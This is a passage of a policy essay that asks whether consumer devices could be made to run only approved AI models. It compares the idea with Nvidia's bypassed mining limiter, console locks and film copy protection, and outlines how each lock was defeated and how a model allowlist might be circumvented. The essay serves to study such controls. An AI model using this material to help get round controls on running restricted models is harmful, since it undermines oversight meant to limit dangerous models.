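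The burden would fall heavily on individuals and small groups. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and much of their work is quantizing and adapting other people's models, which often makes a model fit on a home computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original, where one developer has modified another's modification. According to Hugging Face, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a two-month review would often finish after interest had faded.

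Exempting small models would shorten the approval queue, since models with under a billion weights make up 83% of all downloads. But small models are enough for some serious harms. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that people use openly available models with well under 10 billion weights to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. An exemption at that size would let those models run without approval.

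### Why a list of weights requires a list of programs

An operating system can check a program because the operating system has to launch it. Model weights are data, so they are never launched. A program opens them as it would a photograph or a spreadsheet, then does arithmetic with the numbers inside.

In a public comment that NTIA quotes, the Abundance Institute argues that publishing weights is protected speech. It compares weights to object code, which is a program in the form that a processor reads: "Like object code, model weights communicate information to a computer", in this case one running an inference engine. The inference engine matters for a hardware check because a processor carries out object code directly, but weights have no effect until another program reads them.

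The device can therefore refuse a model only through the software that loads it. The developers of llama.cpp or LM Studio could add a check now, and the OMS tools include a software library for this. But the check is binding only if it covers every program on the device that can do the same arithmetic. Any allowlist of weights thus requires the device to run only approved software, and whoever approves the software must make sure that anything capable of inference applies the check. The loader must also hash the exact copy of the weights that the processor uses, along with any adapter.

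An allowlist of weights implies an allowlist of programs, and how much that would newly restrict owners depends on how open the device is now. Apple already decides which apps most people can install on an iPhone, and it could add a model check to its conditions. PC owners install what they like and write their own programs. Matrix multiplication is also basic to graphics, engineering and statistics, so the requirement would affect much software unrelated to language models. A student's first numerical program would need approval or have to run within limits set by someone else.

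Moving the check into the graphics card would still require restricting all software, because the card cannot distinguish multiplications used to run a model from those used for anything else. Aarne and Petrie's idea of making consumer chips more like games consoles at least makes that restriction explicit.

### Withdrawing an approval

If a program has a security hole, its maker can publish a corrected version and have devices install it. An open-weight developer can publish better weights too, but the old file stays on people's disks, and its signature will always verify. The device therefore has to receive notice from outside that the approval no longer counts.

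The device could ask a server whether a model has been withdrawn each time it runs one. Sharif takes this approach for signing keys. The provider removes a compromised key from a public list, and anyone who looks it up must reject whatever that key has signed. This works for people who use a model over the internet, since they are already online. But many people run models at home so that they don't need a connection or don't have to tell anyone what they are running. The device could instead receive a list of withdrawn models with its system updates, but it would then keep running any newly withdrawn model until the next update.

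The third possibility is to let approvals expire, like the offline licences proposed for data-centre chips. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) points out that a chip can check the expiry date without contacting anyone. Suppose approvals last T days and devices renew them at different times. After an approval is withdrawn, the model keeps running for T/2 days on average and T days at most. With monthly renewal, the average is about two weeks, which is long enough for a good deal of misuse. Daily renewal cuts the average to half a day, but a laptop that spends a weekend offline then can't run any of its models, including the harmless ones. The device also needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

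Expiry dates also don't settle which models should lose approval when a problem is found. If evaluators find a dangerous ability in a base model, its derivatives probably share it, but they have different hashes, so the evaluator would have to find each one. Ritch notes that documentation is often incomplete and a model's descent can be unclear. Any dangerous derivatives the evaluator missed would stay approved, while withdrawing approval from every model that might be related could disable products whose developers had removed the problem.

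### Devices already sold

This applies only to devices built with the check, or to older ones whose hardware could support it through an update. Manufacturers have been selling more than a billion smartphones, roughly 250 million PCs and tens of millions of separate graphics cards a year. Owners tend to keep phones for three or four years and PCs for about five, often longer.

At those rates, about 1.25 billion PCs are in use at any time. Suppose every new PC has the check from some date on, and a fifth of the remaining older PCs go out of use each year, for an average life of five years. After five years, a third of the older PCs, about 410 million, would still be running without the check, and after ten years about 130 million would. Many would have too little memory for the better models, but people who wanted an unrestricted computer would have a reason to keep a good one. These periods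 also begin only when PCs with the new chips go on sale.

Aarne and Petrie treat data-centre chips and consumer cards differently. For existing data-centre chips, they propose a census based on the chipmakers' records, after which some of the chips could be returned to be fitted with the new controls. They think this is feasible because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of these chips, keep them in a limited number of buildings, and already have to keep records for export controls. Recalling consumer cards would be impractical because they are scattered among millions of private owners, many of whom bought them second-hand.

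*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* is more hopeful. New Nvidia cards generally need recent versions of CUDA, which would contain the check, and the author expects the most dangerous future models to run efficiently only on new cards. Large groups of older cards could still run them, but at greater cost. This is plausible for models with trillions of weights, which a home computer couldn't run anyway. But better models have kept appearing for the same consumer hardware. Older machines would become less important only if that progress stopped or if new models began to need something old hardware lacks.

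## Nvidia's mining limiter on gaming graphics cards

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what its gaming cards can compute, though no law required it to. Between February 2021 and October 2022, it sold cards meant to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A mistake by Nvidia largely undid the first version of the limit within a month, and a mining company defeated the second about a year after it went on sale.

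### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Ethereum miners competed to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record. A miner's computer hashed the batch together with a trial number, then tried other numbers until somebody found a hash below a set target and received new coins. A card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of attempts it made per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Each attempt had to read from a very large table in memory, so gaming cards, which have fast memory, suited the job well.

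Ethereum mining made gaming cards hard to buy in early 2021. Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that an RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day, and that miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors. Ethereum miners took in more than $2 billion in May 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia* (2021).

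On 18 February 2021, a week before the $329 RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would mine Ethereum at about half its normal rate. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the aim was to get cards to gamers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason, because miners had sold off their used cards after the previous mining boom, which hurt sales of new ones. It therefore launched a separate line of mining cards, called CMP, with no display outputs, so gamers would have no use for them second-hand.

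The detector was in the driver, the software through which other programs use the card. It looked for specific features of the Ethereum algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. Critics immediately pointed out that people can alter drivers. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the limit was "not just a driver thing" because a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021). Nvidia at first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then said only that "end users" could not, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

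Nvidia did not apply the limiter to cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress explained that it had little choice, since owners could keep using the older drivers.

### A signed driver without the limit

The limiter first failed in March 2021, less than three weeks after the launch. Nvidia gave software developers and members of a Windows testing programme an early driver that lacked part of the limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). With this driver, an RTX 3060 mined at 45 to 50 MH/s, up from 25, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were already circulating.

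Owners could bypass the limiter without breaking any cryptography. The card checked that Nvidia had signed the driver, which it had, but a signature can't show whether a driver contains a limiter. The driver also had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it indefinitely. This was a class break, and each user only had to download the driver. The break was incomplete because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Some of the limiter's other checks for signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached, also still worked.

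Nvidia could fix the problem only in new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May would not work with any driver older than a new release. Smith suspected that Nvidia had blown fuses in the chip to permanently block older firmware, much as games consoles do. In leaked test results relayed by TechPowerUp (2021), one of the revised cards mined at about 21 MH/s from the start of a run. The original had started at 40 MH/s and slowed once the limiter took effect.

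At the end of May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these cards would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers would know what they were getting. The RTX 3090 remained unrestricted.

### A detector for one algorithm

The revised limiter held mining to about half speed for roughly three months. In August 2021, the mining platform NiceHash announced software that restored cards to about 70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The mining program NBMiner achieved much the same. According to RedShark News, the RTX 3060 Ti mined at about 60 MH/s without the limit, 30 with it, and 41 after the partial unlock.

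These programs apparently ran with Nvidia's own drivers. The handshake could stop people from removing the detector, but it could not ensure that the detector caught every mining program. The limiter was also designed around Ethereum. It slowed the mining of a few currencies with similar algorithms but not others, and some miners used a card's spare capacity to mine one of the unrestricted currencies alongside Ethereum.

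On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that its software had removed the limit entirely on most cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's mining speed rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. The starting speed was about 70% of the unlocked speed, so it probably reflects an earlier partial unlock, and Nvidia's intended limit would have been lower still. The original 10 GB RTX 3080 had mined at 98 MH/s before Nvidia introduced the limit. TweakTown expected the limited version to mine at about 43 MH/s, and Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reported almost 100 MH/s for that version after the full unlock.

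NiceHash's full unlock did not work on two models, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. NiceHash soon recovered 90% of full speed on those, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). It did not reveal how the full unlock worked. By early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards of that generation that Nvidia was shipping had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. One program could therefore unlock most of what Nvidia had sold to gamers over the previous year.

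The limiter lost most of its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which does not use mining. In October, Nvidia removed the limit in its latest driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change by mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with nearly the same algorithm, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card's mining speed rose from 75 MH/s on the older driver to 103 MH/s on the new one.

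### What an unlock was worth

Miners had an unusually direct reason to defeat the limiter. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made a profit of about $5 a day in March 2021. Halving the speed of 1,000 such cards would cost a miner roughly $2,500 a day, enough to pay several engineers. Smith and Cutress had compared the limiter to copy protection on films and games on the day it was announced, and warned that it might not last long against people with so much to gain.

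The demand also attracted criminals. Some programs that claimed to remove the limit were malware, and the hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish its own bypass unless Nvidia met its terms, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

By the time the limiter was fully unlocked, the incentive to mine had shrunk. Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day in May 2022, at which rate a new one would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum was expected to abandon mining before that.

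### Card prices and who bought the cards

Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers at better prices. The evidence that the limiter achieved this is weak, although prices did fall at first. The German site 3DCenter tracked retail prices in Germany and Austria for cards from Nvidia and its rival AMD, which had no limiter. Notebookcheck's *GeForce RTX 30 and Radeon RX 6000 average prices fall* reported that in May 2021, Nvidia's cards sold for 318% of list price on average and AMD's for up to 216%. By the end of September, Nvidia's were at 170% and AMD's at 173%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce & AMD Radeon Graphics Cards* (2021). Nvidia's extra markup over AMD had disappeared within about four months of the limited cards going on sale.

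The limiter may have contributed to that, but the price of Ethereum also fell sharply after mid-May. Nvidia's cards had been more attractive to miners, so they would probably have lost more of their premium even without the limiter. Most gamers still could not afford them after the drop. In the second half of 2021, a new RTX 3060 sold for $690 to $750 on eBay, more than twice its list price, according to TechSpot (2021).

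Prices fell much further when mining stopped being profitable. Average eBay prices dropped 57% between January and July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). NiceHash released its full unlock in the middle of that period, and prices kept falling. Mining's profitability evidently affected prices far more than whether the limiter worked.

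The supply figures are also inconclusive. More than 80% of the new-generation gaming chips that Nvidia shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* treats this as a sign that most cards went to gamers, but the figure doesn't show who bought them. Nvidia told investors that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

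Sales of the dedicated mining cards suggest that the limiter did not push many miners away from gaming cards for long. Nvidia had expected sales of $400 million in the quarter that ended in July 2021, but they reached only $266 million. They fell to $105 million in the next quarter and $24 million in the one after that. The partial unlocks appeared in August, just before this drop. The mining cards were also less efficient than many gaming cards and harder to resell, which may explain the weak sales instead. NiceHash later said that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", according to Notebookcheck, but NiceHash makes money from mining and had some interest in saying so.

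The limiter did very little harm to ordinary buyers. In October 2021, Puget Systems, a company that builds workstations, compared two otherwise identical RTX 3070 cards, one with the limiter and one without. It found no loss of speed in video editing, 3D rendering or building 3D models from photographs, and the card with the limiter was slightly faster. The leaked results that TechPowerUp reported showed no difference in games. The limiter did hurt gamers who mined a little when they weren't playing, and anyone who hoped to sell a used card to a miner.

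### How far the comparison with AI goes

A limit on AI models would probably depend on the same components, Nvidia's signed drivers and firmware. It would also have the same problem as in March 2021. Nvidia's engineers would still need unrestricted drivers for their own work, and if one signed copy got out, it could unlock every card that accepted it.

Recognising the forbidden computation would be much harder. In the comments on Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that even mining would be difficult to distinguish from other work, and that Nvidia was in effect committing itself to building an antivirus engine. Another reader replied that cryptocurrencies are far less adaptable than viruses. Everyone who mines a currency has to use the same algorithm, and changing it splits the currency in two. The reply was right about ordinary users, because hardly any normal software looked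 like Ethereum mining and the detector seldom interfered with them.

AI inference has no single fixed algorithm of this kind. Developers keep publishing models with new structures and number formats. Nvidia also sells the cards for inference. Its February 2021 announcement listed deep learning among the uses customers had found for the cards, and promoted DLSS, a feature that uses AI to enlarge game images. A detector that slowed down everything resembling inference would also slow down games that use DLSS. Checking a hash of the weights would avoid this guesswork, but only if every inference program had to run the check.

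Halving the speed would also be less effective against language models than against mining. Nvidia only had to make mining unprofitable, so a partial slowdown could be enough, but a restriction on dangerous models would have to stop them from running at all. A model that writes 27 tokens a second would give the same answers at 13 or 14, which is still faster than most people read.

Most owners would have less reason to defeat such a restriction than miners did, because running an unapproved model at home rarely earns $5 a day. That would help more if each owner had to find their own way round the restriction, but a few developers produced the mining unlocks and everyone else only had to install a program. A limit on models would also have to hold for as long as people kept the cards, whereas Nvidia's had to last only until Ethereum gave up mining, which Ethereum's developers had been planning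 for years.

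## Locks on game consoles

A game console runs only software that its maker has signed, whereas Nvidia's limiter looked for one kind of program and slowed it down. Consoles are therefore the closest thing on sale to a device with an allowlist. Their makers have spent more than 20 years defending these locks against owners who have physical access to the machine and plenty of time. One lock lasted about four months and another more than 12 years.

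Makers lock consoles mainly to protect their income. The textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* explains that buyers pay more attention to the price of a console than to what they will spend on it over the years, so it makes sense to sell the console cheaply and recover the money from games. Widespread copying would ruin this business model. The lock also keeps cheating software out of online matches, which most players welcome.

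Approving games is much easier than approving models would be. A console gets a few thousand games over its life, while Hugging Face gained about that many models every day or two in the first half of 2026. Console makers also earn money from each game, and publishers plan for approval from the start.

### How long the locks lasted

The date when a console's lock was broken depends on what counts as a break. A researcher may show that an attack is possible years before anyone can buy or download a version that works at home.

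| Console | On sale from | First public break | First break that ordinary owners could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Early 2002 | 2002, with add-on chips |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006, through the disc drive | 2006, for copied games only |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Early 2010, one hacker's demonstration | August 2010, with a USB device |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Late 2017, partial demonstrations | April 2018 |
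| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026, one researcher's demonstration | None as of March 2026 |

*Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by the hacking group fail0verflow (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), is the usual source for how long the older consoles took to hack. It lists four months for the original Xbox, 12 months for the Xbox 360 and four years for the PlayStation 3.

The original Xbox's lock failed because Microsoft saved money on parts, according to *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024). The console's start-up code and a secret key travelled unencrypted between chips. Microsoft assumed that amateurs could not read such a fast connection and that nobody with professional equipment would bother. After hackers published the code and key, Microsoft changed the key and the checking method, but the new check failed too. Sellers offered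 modchips, small add-on boards that made the console accept unsigned software, some of which needed no soldering.

Microsoft put the Xbox 360's start-up code inside the main processor so that nobody could read it off a wire. Hackers found the disc drive easier to attack and altered it to accept copied games, but the console still refused unsigned programs. The 12 months on fail0verflow's list apparently refers to a separate software flaw that let people run Linux, a free operating system, until Microsoft fixed it with an update. Later modchips disturbed the processor as it started. Microsoft kept revising the drive and the main board, and Harrison and colleagues found no physical attack that worked on the final version. In October 2026, a developer called Grimdoomer released a lasting hack that needs only software, as Rob (2026) reports in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360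 after 20 years*.

The hacker George Hotz got past one important layer of the PlayStation 3's security in early 2010. In the talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2010, transcript), fail0verflow called this "kind of an academic hack", because it was unreliable and needed awkward hardware. Ordinary owners could get past the console's locks from that August, when a USB device called PS Jailbreak went on sale and cheaper clones followed. In December, fail0verflow announced that a mistake in how Sony produced its digital signatures let outsiders calculate some of the secret signing keys. Hotz published the console's root key four days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone who had that key could sign a program so that it appeared to come from Sony.

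In April 2018, 13 months after the Switch launched, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of its Nvidia chip. The flaw was a class break, and Nintendo could correct the chip only in new consoles, not in the more than 15 million it had already sold. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, also dates the serious modifications to less than two years after launch.

Even a free and easy unlock may attract few owners. By December 2010 Nintendo had sold about 73 million Wii consoles, and the group fail0verflow estimated that 30 million of them had a flaw in their start-up code that it had made public. The group's Homebrew Channel, a free program for running unapproved software, had one million users, or about 1.4% of owners. That figure leaves out people who used other tools because they only wanted copied games. A games company can live with losses of that size, but whether a regulator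 could tolerate a million machines that run any model depends on how much harm the most dangerous models can do.

### What Microsoft built into the Xbox One

The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. Six years later, Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, explained the design in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). He said that every console since the first Atari had eventually played copied games, except the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4. However, *Console Hacking 2016* (marcan42, 2016) had already presented a way to break into the PlayStation 4.

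Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports an earlier version of the talk, the team assumed that the owner would connect equipment to every exposed pin on the board. They trusted only the main chip, because its circuits were too small to alter at a reasonable price. Anything the chip read from the hard drive, disc drive or working memory might be false, so it had to protect itself against all three.

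The team wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to be impossible. Above that price, an owner would usually do better to buy the games. In the terms used earlier, Chen's target seems to apply to c, the cost of opening each further console, more than to C, the cost of the first success. A laboratory could spend a fortune opening one Xbox without hurting Microsoft, unless it learned how to open others cheaply.

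Several features limited what an attacker could gain from a single success. A separate security processor held the console's secrets, which even the main processor could not read. Games and system functions ran in compartments whose memory was encrypted with different keys. The keys also changed between versions of the system software, so breaking one version did not give access to the next, according to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Only the security processor's boot ROM could not be updated, and Microsoft kept it small, with about 19 KB of program code.

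In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference that he had defeated that boot ROM. His attack, which needs soldering and purpose-built equipment, briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the chip makes mistakes during start-up. With the right settings, an attempt works about once in 10,000 tries, and finding those settings takes millions of runs, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. No update can remove the weakness, but Pure Xbox notes that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and X. Microsoft had said in 2018 that the Xbox One X had protection against this kind of attack (Weston, 2018, *Hardening With Hardware*).

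The Xbox One's protections had been partly bypassed before the Bliss hack. In a forum discussion, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, started by the user crtasm, one participant pointed to decrypted games and an older public exploit called Collateral Damage. A programmer who had worked on that exploit replied that it was not a proper hack of the console because it never reached the software that controls the rest of the system. Another participant noted that Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, so the root of trust held until after production ended.

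Gaasedelen's time alone was surely worth far more than $600, but someone may still bring the price of repeating the attack below Chen's target. One participant in the discussion thought a modchip could repeat it at every start-up, though each start might take a while. This would come too late to matter much to Microsoft.

A lock on AI models would need to withstand much more expensive attacks. The price of ten games works as a limit for consoles because a pirate hopes to save roughly that much. Someone who wants a forbidden model for fraud or hacking could expect to gain far more than $600. One unlocked machine could also run the model for other people over the internet, whereas each unlocked console serves one household.

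### Whether a permitted way in protects the lock

Members of fail0verflow had a different explanation for why some locks last. They argued that skilled hackers mostly want to run their own software on hardware they own, and that copied games are a side effect, so a maker that permits Linux gives these hackers no reason to attack. Michael Steil, who joined the group on stage in 2010, said "Linux is inevitable", meaning that either the maker supports it or somebody breaks the lock to install it.

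The PlayStation 3 is the best case for bushing and colleagues' argument. Sony sold it with a feature called OtherOS that let owners install Linux. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the feature, and in April 2010, after Hotz's attack, it removed OtherOS from the older consoles too. bushing and colleagues therefore count 12 months from the closing of the platform to the break, the same as for the Xbox 360. In their talk they went through Sony's security features one by one and found that most did not work. Such a poor lock probably lasted more than three years because few capable people were trying to open it, which supports their argument.

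The dates vary more than the 12-month count suggests. Hotz succeeded about four months after the slim model appeared, PS Jailbreak arrived after 11 months, and fail0verflow gave its talk after 15. Owners of older consoles could still run Linux when Hotz attacked, and he used it as his starting point, which shows that access allowed for hobbyists can also help an attacker.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from the hackers themselves. fail0verflow said it wanted Linux on every PlayStation 3 and did not care about piracy, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. But the first break that ordinary owners could use, PS Jailbreak, was popular for playing copied games, and fail0verflow did not know who had made it.

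The Xbox One seems at first to support the theory too, because it has an official developer mode. Owners can switch any retail console into this mode to test their own programs, but they must switch back to play retail games, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. Microsoft had promised such a feature in July 2013. Two years later it still would not say when the feature would arrive, according to Game Informer's *Microsoft Doesn't Have An Update On Retail Devkit Promise* (2015). The mode launched on 30 March 2016, the day SiliconANGLE published *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016).

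The Xbox One's lock had already held for 28 months, more than twice as long as the Xbox 360's, when developer mode gave users a permitted way to run their own code. Developer mode therefore can't explain why the lock held during that period, except perhaps by persuading some hackers to wait for it. It may well have helped the lock hold for the next ten years.

Better engineering explains more of the Xbox One's resistance to hacking. Harrison and colleagues describe how it corrected particular mistakes in each of Microsoft's two earlier consoles. The start-up code no longer crossed the circuit board in readable form, the disc drive checked its own software, and someone who took over the main processor could no longer read the secret keys. Steil had noticed the same pattern across a dozen devices. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, his written version of the argument, reports a fairly clear correlation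 between the quality of a lock and the time it took to break. The Wii, which had little protection beyond encrypted start-up code, lasted one month. Steil's times are rough, since one version of his list says the first iPhone took a month to break and another says 11 days.

The risk of losing online play also deterred people from modifying consoles. Microsoft's servers can use remote attestation to turn away altered consoles. In November 2009 Microsoft barred modified Xbox 360s, reportedly as many as a million, from its online service. This was a serious loss for people who had bought a console to play against their friends. A lock on models would lack this deterrent, since people can run models offline.

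The Xbox One may also have gone unhacked for so long because few people cared. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* recalls that many players preferred the PlayStation 4, and most of the Xbox One's games came out on PC, where they were easier to copy. One participant in the forum discussion argued that the Xbox had few big exclusive games and little presence outside the United States. Another answered that it had about 35% of the world market against its direct competitors, and that breaking a Microsoft product brings prestige whatever its sales. The original Xbox also sold far fewer units than the PlayStation 2, but it was hacked anyway. The overlap with PC games is a more convincing explanation than low popularity, since it removed much of the reason to copy games on the console.

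Strong engineering seems to be the main reason the Xbox One resisted attack for so long, given what Gaasedelen had to do to break it. The permitted way to run other software and the lack of exclusive games also reduced the number of people who tried. Nobody can test how the console would have fared with a weaker chip or more popular games, but the PlayStation 5 is a useful comparison. It went nearly six years without a break that was both widespread and easy to use, even though Sony offered no official way to run other systems on it.

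An allowlist of models would give many different groups a motive to break it. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* criticises Microsoft for using one lock to keep out Linux, amateur software and copied games, which gave three groups of attackers a single target. A check on models would likewise give researchers, hobbyists, companies with private fine-tuned models and criminals a common target. Most of them would want nothing dangerous, but any of them could publish a break that the criminals then used.

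### The breaks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, a jailbreak, which removes the maker's restrictions, became available for the PlayStation 5. It worked on practically any console with system software in a wide range of versions, and owners could use it to play games without paying. Sony responded with an update that people had to install to keep their online features, followed by another on 21 October, according to Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*. Owners who stay offline can ignore both updates.

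The following month, someone reportedly jailbroke the Nintendo Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about 16 months after the console's launch. Mirchandani (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*, writes that the jailbreak makes it possible to run amateur software and altered games, but that it has limits and is not a one-click process. The jailbreak therefore counts as a demonstration for now.

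*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes people with little skill using AI tools to reverse-engineer locked consoles. This is a journalist's impression, and two breaks in two months could be a coincidence. But AI agents have also become much better at finding security flaws in general. If they make the first break easier, the 12 years that the Xbox One's lock lasted are a poor guide to how long a lock designed today would last. Makers can use the same tools to search their own code for flaws, but they have to check a boot ROM before the chip goes into production.

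Microsoft seems to be moving towards more openness. In October it announced Xbox Labs, a division for exploring new technology, which Barr reads as an attempt to work with the people who modify games and consoles. A regulator with a list of dangerous models could hardly make the same choice, because it would risk something worse than a company's lost sales.

### What owners lost

In April 2010, a Sony update removed the PlayStation 3's ability to run Linux, which some people had bought the console to do. Owners who refused the update lost online play. Sony had said that dropping Linux from the slim model would save money, but fail0verflow got Linux running on that model without major changes and concluded that there was no technical obstacle. Owners sued, and the case, Ventura v. Sony, ended in 2018 with a $3.75 million settlement that offered each eligible owner up to $65.

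Withdrawing approval from a model would put device owners in much the same position. Someone who had built a business on that model would have to choose between losing the model and refusing every later update, including security fixes.

Locking or unlocking a console can leave it unusable. The group fail0verflow found the Wii's software so fragile that people could easily disable the machine by accident, with no official way to repair it, so the group wrote a recovery tool. Nintendo issued nine updates in three years. By the group's count, only one added a feature that anybody would want, and the others mostly closed security holes. Since 2025, Nintendo has reserved the right in its user agreement to make a console permanently unusable if its owner breaks the rules on modification. Someone who buys a console second-hand may have no way of knowing whether the previous owner broke those rules.

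Console locks make repairs harder because they have to reject unverified replacement parts. Each Xbox 360 disc drive shared a secret with its own console, so an owner could not replace it with a drive from another console. This pairing made it harder to install a drive altered for piracy, but it also blocked a cheap and legitimate repair. The Xbox One has a similar problem. Gaasedelen's break makes it possible to replace failed storage and to separate a disc drive from its original console, according to *The Xbox One's 13-year security run ends in a shower of sparks* (2026), but the method is so difficult that few repair shops will attempt it.

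Archivists need the console's system software to study how it worked and to build emulators, programs that let a newer computer run the old games. TechSpot notes that the 2026 break gives them their first way to get it, and that this access will matter more once Microsoft closes the online services. Laws against breaking copy protection may still restrict what archivists can do with the software.

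## Copy protection for films

Studios encrypt their films, and only players from licensed manufacturers hold the keys to decrypt them. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but the copy is useless without a key. The owner of a Blu-ray player can still watch home videos that nobody has approved, whereas a games console runs only programs that its maker has signed.

The seller of an online film encrypts the file once with a content key. Each customer then receives a licence containing that key, in a form only their player can read, and rules about what the customer may do. Erickson and Mulligan describe how the player applies these rules in *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement*. The player intercepts each action, such as playing or copying, and looks for a rule that allows it. If it finds none, it sends a request to a licence server, which checks the user and the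 device before answering. Discs have to work without a server, so manufacturers build the keys into the players. In both cases, the secret keys are stored on a machine owned by the customer they are meant to restrict.

### How the four systems leaked

Each of the main systems had its first public failure within about three years.

| System | Introduced | First public failure | What failed | Did revocation repair it? |
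|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 1996 | 1999 | Weak secret cipher | No |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD | 2006 | December 2006 | Keys recovered from players | Only for later discs, until the next leak |
| Protected video cable (HDCP) | 2000 | 2001 on paper; master key published in 2010 | Flawed design | No, a new version replaced it |
| Streaming in browsers (Widevine) | About 2013 | 2016 | Browser flaw, later recovered keys | Partly, through updates |

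Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the electronics industry added some at the last minute. Its keys were 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion combinations, but poor design cut their effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 combinations, according to *Copyright and DRM*. A Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, worked out the secret cipher and wrote a decryption program called DeCSS. The industry could not change the cipher without making every existing player obsolete.

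The DVD industry had also left some customers with no lawful way to watch their discs. It required makers of player software to keep their code secret, which ruled out open-source players for Linux. As with the PlayStation 3, people who wanted to use Linux had a reason to attack a lock meant to stop copying.

Manufacturers had mixed motives too. Region codes stopped a DVD sold in America from playing in Europe, and buyers preferred players that let them turn this off. *Copyright and DRM* jokes that every company therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would please customers while a competitor took the blame from Hollywood. Makers of PCs and graphics cards might face the same temptation if a law required them to block popular AI models.

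Blu-ray's designers used a standard 128-bit cipher and planned for the possibility that players' keys would leak. Every disc carries a block of data that each licensed player combines with its own keys to work out the film's decryption key. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body can change the block on new discs so that the leaked keys don't work on them.

Pay-television companies had already found an efficient way to cut off a single smartcard. They arranged subscribers' cards in a binary tree, with a key for each branch, and gave each card the keys on its own path. To revoke a card, the company sends a new master key to the half of the tree without that card, then to the quarter next to the card's own, and so on. Ten million cards need about 24 levels, because 2^24 is roughly 17 million. The company also has to replace the branch keys that the revoked card held, but the whole change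 takes fewer than 50 messages. Blu-ray copy protection uses a related tree.

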